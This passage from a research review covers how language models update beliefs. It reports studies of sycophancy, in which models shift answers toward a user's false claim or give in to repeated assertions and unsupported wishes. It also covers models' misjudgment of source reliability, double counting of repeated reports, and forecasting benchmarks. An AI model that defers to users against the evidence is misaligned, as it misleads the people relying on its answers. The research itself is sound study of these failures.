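| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models shifted their probabilities further toward an opinion when the user held it than when a named person did, although neither had any stated expertise. In the smallest model, the extra shift was enough to move a probability from 50% to 76%. In GPT-4o-mini, it would move 50% only to 52%, and about four-fifths of that model's total shift occurred regardless of who held the opinion.

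*BASIL* also measures whether the user's opinion moves a model away from its Bayesian posterior. Suppose a model's own numbers imply a posterior of 0.57, but it under-reacts to the evidence and states 0.50. If it then moves to 0.57 because the user expects the outcome, its error disappears by accident. The researchers call this a compensatory distortion. When Claude Haiku 4.5 moved towards the user's opinion, its typical error fell by 9 percentage points if it had under-reacted to the evidence and rose by 3 points if it had over-reacted. Over all cases the error hardly changed, so a reader who saw only the average could have concluded that the user's opinion did no harm.

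Error rises after over-reaction because a model whose estimate is already too high gets further from the right value by moving up. The Bayesian posterior also gives the opinion no weight, so even a small and reasonable response to it can count as an error. The comparison between a named person and the user avoids that problem and is the stronger evidence of sycophancy.

### Repeating a false claim

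A user who repeats a claim without adding a reason provides almost no new evidence. If a model treated each repetition as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, six repetitions would raise the probability it assigns to a false claim from 10% to 56%.

A University of Arizona team tested seven models in long conversations containing repeated false statements and published the results in *Scientific Reports*. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least, according to University of Arizona News' *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics.

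Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which is inconsistent but does not look like a steady drift towards the user's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 ranked most persuadable under increasingly argumentative prompts, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret. Its rank is therefore weak evidence that it changed its position.

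Four models corrected all of their errors when they had a second opportunity. This is only limited reassurance, because a model that reversed every challenged answer would also correct all its errors on true-or-false statements. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology found that a follow-up nudge from the user raised agreement with a false claim by 28%, according to the institute's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*.

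### Two accounts of the cause

Many researchers think models learn sycophancy from human approval. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes high-reward responses more likely. If raters prefer responses that agree with the user, the trained model will agree with users more.

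Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β*r*), where *r* is its reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(β*r*) than correcting ones. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and agreement always earns one more unit of reward than correction. The rate of agreement rises to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2.

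Researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Although correction scored higher on average for most prompts, the RLHF-trained model they tested was still more sycophantic than its counterpart without RLHF.

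Raters may reward agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception and believe the answer is correct.

In a paper with Cheng and Orgad, Itai Shapira argues that the approval account puts too much emphasis on the user. On this view, models revise their answers in response to all sorts of claims in the context, and sycophancy occurs when this useful process gives a user's assertion too much weight. Earlier results fit this view. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, models discounted their prior beliefs even more after a tool's output than after a user's sentence, and models tested by Kumaran and colleagues overreacted to disagreement from another model.

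The two accounts are partly compatible, since training on approval could produce a model that gives users' claims too much weight in every situation. Their predictions differ if the approval account means that a model is trying to please the user in the current conversation. In that case, its answers should depend on whether the claim is the user's and whether the user will see the reply.

### Changing the source and the audience

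Shapira and colleagues tested both predictions on two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They used multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. To each question they added a sentence in favour of the most plausible wrong option, according to Llama-3.3-70B.

The models moved toward the claim far more often when it was credited to an apparently credible source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool, than when it was presented as the user's belief. When a user reported that a tool had returned the answer, most models moved nearly as much as when the tool returned it directly. A smaller effect was specific to the user, who still had more influence than an ordinary third party, such as a friend. This agrees with *BASIL*.

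The models also adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt described its source as more accurate (20, 50 or 90%). On a question with ten options, these accuracies correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.25, 9 and 81 if the source's errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. The models were therefore sensitive to the source's stated reliability, but judging whether they updated by the right amount would require knowing how confident they were beforehand.

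In another test, the user supported one wrong answer and an outside source supported a different one. The researchers also ran the test with the two answers swapped, to control for one being more plausible. When the models changed their answer, they more often followed the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. A model that put pleasing the user first would have sided with the user more often.

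The audience test kept the user's false belief in the prompt and changed who would see the answer. According to the prompt, either the user would see the answer and could respond, or only a private grader would see it. The false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. To check that the models had understood the difference, the researchers asked them who would receive the output. They also had the models choose between earning points only if the user saw the response and earning a fixed number of points regardless.

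This is good evidence against one form of approval-seeking, in which a model adjusts its factual answer to suit whoever it infers is watching. It does not rule out a habit of agreement, learned through RLHF, that operates regardless of who is watching. Both prompts also told the model that its score depended only on factual correctness, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user even in the visible condition. The models replied with an option letter, so the test could not detect flattery or softened disagreement in ordinary prose.

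One result from smaller models fits the approval account better. Shapira and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B prompts in which the user only wished for an answer, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by an option. A wish is no evidence about a science question, yet Llama gave in 58% of the time and Qwen 74%. Qwen gave in less often to ordinary opinions and doubts, at 51%. The models may have treated the wish as an instruction or copied the option it mentioned, but the strength of the evidence cannot explain these results.

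### Disabling the weights that support sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether sycophancy and other in-context updating depend on the same parts of a network. This requires access to a model's weights, so they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B instead of the GPT and Claude models. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it had given in to a user's unsupported suggestion or doubt. They estimated how much less likely each sycophantic response would become if they set each weight to zero. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Of the billions that remained, they set to zero the 1,000 with the largest estimated effect.

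| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of giving in to the user | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Shift towards a right answer that a reliable source proposes | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Shift towards a wrong answer that a reliable source proposes | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Shift away from a wrong answer that a reliable source doubts | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

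The shifts are in log-odds. The targeted change made the models less sycophantic but also less responsive to reliable corrections. It left most other abilities close to their original level, including the ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. Setting 1,000 random weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect on sycophancy.

The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About 39% of the selected weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as those selected for sycophancy. For comparison, the overlap was 85% and 70% when they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, and only about 1% when they selected weights for factual recall. Sycophancy and other updating therefore rely on some of the same weights, but far from all.

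The shared part may be simpler than a mechanism for weighing evidence. In Llama, disabling the weights roughly halved the shift towards a right answer named in the prompt, but reduced the shift by only about 15% when a source doubted the model's wrong answer without naming the right one. This suggests that many of these weights help Llama copy a proposed answer. In Qwen, the response to doubt fell by about a third or more, so copying is a less complete explanation there.

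Disabling the weights did not consistently reduce flattering feedback on users' poems, arguments and mathematics. Approval-seeking may therefore still explain flattery, even if it explains little about how models revise factual answers.

### Resisting users and accepting evidence

If the two kinds of updating are linked, a model may look less sycophantic only because it changes its answers less readily. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer from a user and from a source described as trustworthy. In half of the questions, the model was initially right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

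| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 resisted users much better, but it also rejected most suggestions from credible sources. Sonnet 5 accepted too much from users but distinguished more between them and credible sources, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus 5.

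Which model does better depends on who is usually right. Suppose that textbooks are right in 90% of their disagreements with a model and users in 20%, and that the model is right in the rest. If the adoption rates were the same for right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 would be wrong in 68% of its disagreements with textbooks and Sonnet 5 in 12%. In disagreements with users, Opus 5 would be wrong 33% of the time and Sonnet 5 67%.

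Differences between models could reflect only how confident they were in their initial answers, so the researchers also varied the instructions given to each model. System prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user, without mentioning other sources, made models less likely to accept answers from credible sources as well as from the user. Across the four GPT and Claude models, the two reductions were correlated at 0.87.

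A benchmark that measures only resistance to users would rank Opus 5 above Sonnet 5 and not measure what Opus 5 loses. Botas and colleagues similarly warn that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on the Pander Score. A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026) describes one alternative, a training method called Holistic DPO that balances examples of positive and negative persuasion.

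## Source reliability and repeated claims

To reject weak opinions and still accept good corrections, a model has to judge how reliable each source is and whether a new report adds anything to the earlier ones. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two newspapers that rely on the same wire-service report would give him more evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but less than two newspapers with their own reporters.

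Suppose he starts at 50% and each paper is right 80% of the time. When the papers share a wire report, the wire service is right 90% of the time and each paper independently reverses the wire report 12.5% of the time, so each paper is still right 80% of the time.

| Reports that agree | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| One newspaper | 4 | 0.80 |
| Two copies of that newspaper | 4 | 0.80 |
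| Two newspapers using one wire report | 7.6 | 0.88 |
| Two independent newspapers | 16 | 0.94 |

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that each distinct observation counts once, however many reports pass it on. Double counting means treating dependent reports as independent.

### A professor, a friend and a dog

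Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how much a suggested answer influences three small reasoning models: Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3-3B. They added a sentence to four-option exam questions saying that a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog thought a particular option was right. They ran each of 800 questions 200 to 500 times with and without this sentence, and estimated the probability of the suggested option as the share of runs that chose it.

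Each hint added a roughly constant amount to the option's log-odds, for any starting probability between 10% and 90%. The professor's hint added 3.86 on average in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma, while the dog's added 2.40 and 2.08. The friend's hint had almost the same effect as the dog's. An option that started at 25% in Qwen would rise to about 79% after the dog's hint and 94% after the professor's.

Bayes' rule requires a constant shift for a source of fixed reliability. A constant shift also implies a prior weight close to 1, whereas Kawada and Kellis found much lower weights in arithmetic. Part of the difference may be because models reasoned before answering in the hint study but not in the arithmetic study. The two studies also estimated the weight differently, one by comparing different questions and the other by comparing wrong answers to the same question.

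The size of the shift is harder to defend. On a four-option question, a shift of 2.40 would be the right response to an adviser who is correct 79% of the time. The user may have picked the letter and credited it to the dog as a joke, in which case the hint contains some information. Guo and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their tests of Qwen and Gemma by crediting the suggestion to an independent predictor that had a stated accuracy and, when wrong, chose at random among the wrong options.

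| Stated accuracy | Correct shift in log-odds | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rules the option out | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

A predictor with chance accuracy should have no effect, but it raised the share of runs in which Qwen chose the suggested option from 49% to 85%. As stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct shift increases by 5.89, but Qwen's increased by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40.

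Telling the models that a professor thought the answer was *not* a particular option lowered that option's log-odds by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Describing the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model raised the log-odds of the option it endorsed by less than stating that its accuracy was 0%, but the average shift was still slightly positive, at 0.44 in both models.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training could cause this insensitivity. They trained a tiny transformer on an informative source and an uninformative one, then rewarded it equally for following either. The transformer began to follow the uninformative source too, though less than the informative one. Nobody has shown that the same thing happened in the three language models, since that would require checkpoints from their training.

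### "Someone said that"

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang tested a subtler cue by presenting the same fact either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". Each item described a scene and asked for the probability of a statement about it. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water festival nearby should make rain less likely. The study covered 15 configurations, each a combination of a model, its settings and the way it was run.

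When the prompt stated the fact directly, the models' probabilities moved an average of 16 to 29 points in the direction that human annotators expected. When the prompt attributed the fact to an anonymous speaker, this movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of the 15 configurations. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B. A reduction is reasonable because an anonymous speaker may be wrong, but Jhang's labels give only the expected direction, so we cannot tell from them whether the reduction was the right size.

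Both models updated in the wrong direction more often with the reported wording. The share of such updates rose from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo-2-7B. Discounting alone should shrink an update without reversing it, and Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of some updates as well as their size. Noise could explain part of this, because it reverses small updates more easily than large ones.

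The models also discounted weakening and strengthening facts by different amounts. With the reported wording, GPT-6.1 Sol's average fall after weakening facts shrank from 24.7 points to 16.5, while its average rise after strengthening facts shrank only from 25.9 to 23.3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar pattern, but OLMo-2-7B discounted only the strengthening facts. A fixed level of distrust in anonymous speakers would not easily explain these differences.

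The format of the question affected the results more than its wording did. When Jhang asked for one probability, 25–42% of answers in the three main configurations were at most 5% or at least 95%. Asking for five weighted estimates and averaging them reduced that share to 4–14%. Extreme answers hide updating because a model that starts at 100% cannot go higher. But the models also responded less to evidence in the five-estimate format. The average movement fell from 20.0 points to 6.3 in OLMo-2-7B and from 25.3 to 22.8 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Someone comparing two models' sensitivity to evidence should therefore use the same format for both.

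### Knowing which source is better

A model that ignores a source's reliability may have failed to notice it, or may have noticed it but not used it. To tell these apart, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios in which two observers disagree and the prompt describes how often each has been right before. In separate prompts, they asked 13 models which observer had the better record and which observer's claim the model supported. They then swapped the two records. In other conditions, they varied whether the reports came from independent evidence.

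| Model | Identifies the better record | Change in choices after swapping records, in points | Change in choices with independence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All six models could identify the better track record, but they ranged from ignoring it to always following it. GPT-5.4 mostly ignored track records and responded strongly to independence. GPT-6 Sol did the opposite, but its score of 0.7 doesn't show that it overlooked independence, because independence can't change the choices of a model that always sides with the better record. Qwen3.8-27B may also have become more or less confident without switching sides, which wouldn't be visible in its choices.

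A model's failure to use a record can sometimes be reduced. Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models an organised list of the evidence. Adding a principle for weighing that evidence increased the effect of swapping records by 39 and 47 points.

### Repetition as false support

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or object, and credited each table to a different source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. The researchers then added support for the social media side in three ways and measured the average change in preference:

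| Support for the social media claim | Number of tables | Change in preference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two users | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user, repeated | 2 | 30.0 |
| Two users | 2 | 33.9 |

Repeating one user's table had about five times the effect of adding a second user and was enough to reverse the models' preference for the government source, even though the repeated table added no evidence. A second user does add some evidence, so a model might reasonably side with two users against one agency. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and chose an answer without reasoning. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect of repetition but usually did not restore their original preferences.

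Paraphrased repetition resembles search results more closely than verbatim repetition does. For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 15,058 web documents on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and gave four models only documents that opposed their initial answer. Paraphrases of a single document reversed more answers (70 to 77%) than distinct documents did (63 to 68%), but a reversal took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents.

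The two results are compatible if the additional reversals came from answers that were harder to change, because the averages include only answers that changed. The results show double counting, though they don't clearly support Naphade's conclusion that a paraphrase can persuade more than independent evidence. An average of about two means that many answers stayed the same after the first version of a document and changed after a rewording of it, when the rewording should have added almost nothing.

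Repetition can also come from the model itself, when people quote its output and the quotations appear in a later prompt. Huang, Liu and colleagues simulated this with Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, after training both to estimate probabilities from reports with labelled origins. Eight relays, each quoting the model's previous probability, moved the log-odds by about 1 on average, enough to turn 50% into 73%, even though the prompts stated that the relays contained no new observation. Kawada and Kellis point out a related risk in systems of several AI agents, where three agents that share a model family or document collection may provide far less evidence than three independent agents would.

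### Why some frontier models do better

These failures seem to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that recent GPT and Claude models defer more to sources with a higher stated accuracy. But the small Qwen model also deferred more as accuracy rose, and it still trusted poor sources far too much. The lowest accuracy in the frontier test was 20%, about twice the rate of guessing on a ten-option question, so every source provided some evidence. The test therefore could not have revealed the small models' most striking error, following a source that is no better than chance.

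Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) test newer models more exactly in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In each of 2,976 problems, two sources gave three reports each about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated this rate, the prior and how the reports depended on each other. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probability and measure how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source counted as. The correct number is 3 if the reports err independently and 1 if they are copies. At two intermediate levels of dependence, it is 1.70 and 1.27.

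Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched both intermediate values to within 0.01. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave weights of 2.64 and 2.18, and it counted three copies as 2.91 reports. Counting the copies this way would by itself raise a 50% prior to 86% instead of 65%. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the prior, with weights of 0.67 and 0.78.

A blanket instruction to count each source once can make models less accurate. Opus and Sol followed it exactly even when the three reports were independent, and their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The same instruction made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent.

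Model size explains only part of these differences. The hint study tested only models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, but repetition swayed models of up to 72 billion, and GPT-5.4 made little use of track records it could identify perfectly. Shao and colleagues ran Opus and Sol with some reasoning and Haiku and Luna with none, so their comparison cannot separate general ability from the use of reasoning.

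Models differ in how well they use accuracy rates stated in the prompt. Shao and colleagues' task becomes a calculation when the prompt gives the rates and the dependence between sources, and Opus and Sol performed it almost perfectly. The two small models in the hint study also had explicit rates and reasoned before answering, but the rates barely affected their answers. Doing the calculation well does not show that a model can estimate the reliability of a blog post, or notice that two articles have the same origin, when the prompt states neither.

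Source labels influenced the small models at least as much as stated accuracy did. In Qwen3.5-2B, changing the label from dog to professor raised the shift by 1.46, the same as raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95%. In Gemma, changing the label had more than three times the effect of changing the accuracy. Kawada and Kellis note that a label changes the weight of a claim even when nothing in the prompt confirms where the claim came from. A model that relies on labels will therefore give a professor's claim more weight than a dog's, but anyone who can add text to its prompt can falsely attribute a claim to a professor.

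## Models as forecasters

News articles rarely come with a reliability rating, so a model that forecasts real events has to estimate how reliable each one is, detect when two articles repeat the same story, and combine the evidence with its prior beliefs. Most of the biases described so far can therefore affect a forecast.

### From a question to a probability

In most forecasting systems, a model takes a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates in June, and writes search queries. A search engine returns articles published before the forecast date. The model selects the relevant ones, often summarises them, and states a probability. Because the articles and reasoning can vary between runs, many systems repeat the process several times and average the probabilities.

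An updating bias can enter at each step. A model that already expects a cut may search mostly for signs of one. It may select five versions of one news agency report and count them as five separate reports. When it states a probability, it may give too little weight to its prior or too much to the last article. Averaging several runs does not remove the errors they all share.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a forecaster's losses into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding all the evidence available at the time, as when an agent misses the decisive article. The reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability other than the one supported by the evidence it found, as when an agent reads that article but barely changes its forecast.

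### Why a good score can hide bad updates

Researchers usually grade forecasts by their average squared error, the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities given as well as on how often the predictions are right. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6, for which Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Both predict that the event will happen, so they are right equally often, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

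Even so, the score is a blunt instrument for detecting bad updates. If the evidence supports a probability *q* and the model states *p*, its expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Only the second term depends on the model. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 and the model moves to 0.7, the mistake adds 0.01 to the expected score. Over a hundred such questions, luck typically changes Alice's average score by about 0.01 too.

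A forecaster can also score well without updating well, because its starting probability was good or its prompt contained a market price it could copy. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) found a much stronger link between updating and final skill after accounting for how well calibrated the starting forecasts were. The paper recommends that researchers scoring an update account for the starting forecast and how far that forecast could still move.

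In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs by leading agents on 30 live questions for errors such as overstating evidence or changing a probability without support. Runs with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them.

### EvolveCast and the evidence for under-reaction

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) presents EvolveCast, which scores models' forecast updates against those of the Metaculus crowd. The researchers chose yes-or-no questions with at least 100 human forecasts and treated each new comment under a question as a sign of possible news. For each comment, they searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the title and headline of the one most similar to it. This produced 1,613 question-news pairs.

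The six models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek had trained three of them to reason like its larger R1, and the other three were their ordinary counterparts. Each model rated the event's likelihood from 1 to 10, first as of the day the question opened and then as of the day of the article, with the headline in the prompt.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models' forecasts often move in the right direction but by much too little. Their main results only weakly support the claim about direction. They classified every change as up, down or no change, and the models' stated ratings matched the crowd in 22 to 35% of cases, while choosing among the three at random would match in a third. The rating scale made agreement harder, because a change in the crowd's forecast from 60% to 63% counted as up, but the models' ten-step scale could not express a change that small. Models did better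 when the researchers asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

The evidence that models move too little has a different weakness. The benchmark reports the average squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which corresponds to a typical gap of 15 or 16 points. If the crowd rises by 10 points, a model that doesn't move and a model that rises by 20 have the same error. Jhang criticizes the main results for never directly comparing how far the models and the humans moved. The benchmark's researchers also rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns certainty into 0.73, while the models' ratings could go up to 1.

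The crowd had also read other news in the meantime, so an ideal forecaster who saw only one headline would often update less than the crowd did.

Yuan and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the three reasoning models every headline in order. Agreement with the crowd fell from 35% to 32% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Both also became more likely to report a change when the crowd's forecast had stayed the same. Adding the crowd's forecast to the prompt did not measurably improve the results. These models seem to have used news poorly in general, with consistent under-reaction only part of the problem.

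A larger model followed human forecasters much better in *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past news to agents in chronological order. GPT-5.5's revisions closely followed price movements on the prediction market Polymarket, and sometimes came before them. They lagged slightly on some questions, which the researchers attribute to the lack of social media posts in the news collection. The comparison covers only questions that had a matching market, and GPT-5.5 did significantly worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a British parliamentary election. Still, the under-reaction in EvolveCast may be weak evidence about current models.

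### When news makes forecasts worse

News can also move a model too far. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models 150 questions from prediction markets, with and without up to ten news snippets from before each question's creation date. The table averages the share of correct answers over GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
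|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Across all categories, accuracy fell slightly, from 64% without news to 62% with it. Each category had only 25 questions, so a single answer changes a model's score in that category by 4 points, and the differences between categories are uncertain. GPT-5 did at least as well with news as without it in every category, but the other three models did worse with news on average.

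Karkar and Chopra trace the harmful changes to three kinds of error. The first is recency bias. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a date in June, a model correctly answered no, then switched to yes after reading recent headlines about record highs. The second is giving too much weight to rumours. A model correctly rated it unlikely that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, but reversed its forecast after reading that such a rise was likely. The third is a change in how the model interprets the question. A model was asked when applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open. After reading the news, it answered as if the question concerned the Mid-America Trucking Show.

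In the trucking example, the model misunderstood the question, so its mistake doesn't show how it weighs evidence. The other two examples are consistent with over-reaction but cannot establish it. Headlines about record highs are some evidence that an index will pass a nearby level, and a reasonable update will sometimes end on the wrong side of 50%. Also, in all the examples the news changed a right answer to a wrong one, although in finance it must have changed more answers from wrong to right.

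A drift in the average forecast is better evidence of bias, because chance errors should largely cancel across many questions. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to forecast 500 resolved questions, 15% of which had resolved yes. The average forecast was 0.20 when the system kept no articles and 0.46 when it kept three to five.

Part of that rise probably comes from differences between the questions, since events with more coverage may be more likely to happen. But Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast still rose from 0.33 without a news search to 0.49 with one on the same questions. Its starting average was already more than twice the true rate, so informative news should have lowered it. The model seems to have taken articles about a possible event as evidence that the event would happen. This adds to a bias in starting estimates, as *OptimismBench*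 found that most models overestimated whichever outcome the question mentioned.

Lu and Zhang also found that changing the publisher's name on the same articles from a major news agency to an obscure site barely affected the forecasts. By contrast, the models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred government agencies and newspapers to social media users. Those models had to choose between two contradictory sources, which may draw more attention to the source labels than a stack of articles on one topic does.

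### News alongside a market price

Many forecasting systems also show the model a prediction market's current price. Traders on these markets buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. The price reflects what many traders know, unlike the random numbers in anchoring experiments, so a model should give it considerable weight.

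Yang and colleagues built Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which 23 models forecast 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three-quarters of them in sports. Every model received the same news and the latest prices. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market price, a difference well within the margin of error. The other models in the main comparison scored between 0.189 and 0.219. Betting a dollar on each contract according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned 94 cents on average.

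The price probably accounts for much of this performance. In a test on 100 events, models that saw only the price did almost as well on average as models that saw both the price and the news, though their scores varied more. Models that saw neither did worst.

Several leading models were more accurate than the market far ahead of an event, but less accurate in the last three hours. Copying the current price would have matched the market's accuracy, so the models' late departures from that price made their forecasts worse on average. Yang and colleagues attribute the market's late advantage to how quickly traders absorb breaking news.

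They also report that models are more cautious than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 1, even when the price was close to a dollar, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. But the comparison includes only contracts on events that happened. A model that pulled every probability towards the middle would tend to fall below the market price on those contracts, and so would one that underestimated the probability of every event. Distinguishing between these biases also requires contracts on events that did not happen.

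Some of the caution may have been justified. GPT-5's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and how often the events occurred, was 0.042, compared with 0.069 for the market. If market prices were somewhat too extreme, a forecaster was right to give probabilities closer to 50%.

### Keeping a written belief

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* presents the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a system that makes the model write down its belief as it searches. At each of up to ten steps, the model records a probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. It then chooses the next search or submits its forecast. The record stays in the context throughout the run. The system averages the forecasts from five independent runs.

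The written belief helped two of three models on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that mixes prediction-market questions with questions about data such as share prices. On the market questions, it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. Gemini 3 Flash also improved, but GPT-5.4 did not. All three models saw the market price in these tests.

It is unclear why the record helps. It cut the variation between runs on market questions by about two-thirds in the two Gemini models, but in GPT-5.4 the variation rose slightly. Rereading a stated probability at every step might keep the model from discounting its prior or drifting away from a good market price. The record could also entrench a bad first guess, since He and colleagues found, using their Martingale Score, that forecasts tend to move further towards the side a model already favours.

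The model may not need the older search results once it has summarised them. In a smaller test on 100 new questions, a version that kept only the latest belief and search result scored slightly better than one that kept the whole history, though the difference could be due to chance.

One run shows how erratic the updates can be. A model was forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at a probability of 0.50 and fell to 0.05 because attempts to rename places usually fail. It then rose to 0.65 after finding the presidential order and learning that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there for several searches, including one showing that WorldAtlas uses fixed images for its maps. The model took this into account only when it submitted its forecast, dropping to 0.28.

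The site did not make the change, so a grader who saw only the final probabilities would have ranked this run the most accurate of the five, which averaged 0.57. But the run's rise from 0.05 to 0.65 implies a likelihood ratio of about 35, and its last drop came with no new evidence.

### Replacing the model's judgment with arithmetic

Bayes' rule might combine evidence better than a model that updates this unevenly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tested this on 80 questions, giving each method the same sequence of search results. In the versions that applied Bayes' rule explicitly, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical each result was under each outcome. A program then converted the ratings into a log likelihood ratio, multiplied it by a discount and added it to the log-odds.

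| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Starting probability, no evidence | 0.136 |
| Best explicit calculation | 0.117 |
| Model updates its own written belief | 0.088 |

The explicit calculation produced less than half as much improvement as the model achieved by updating its own belief. The researchers had chosen the discount that worked best on these same questions, which should have favoured the calculation.

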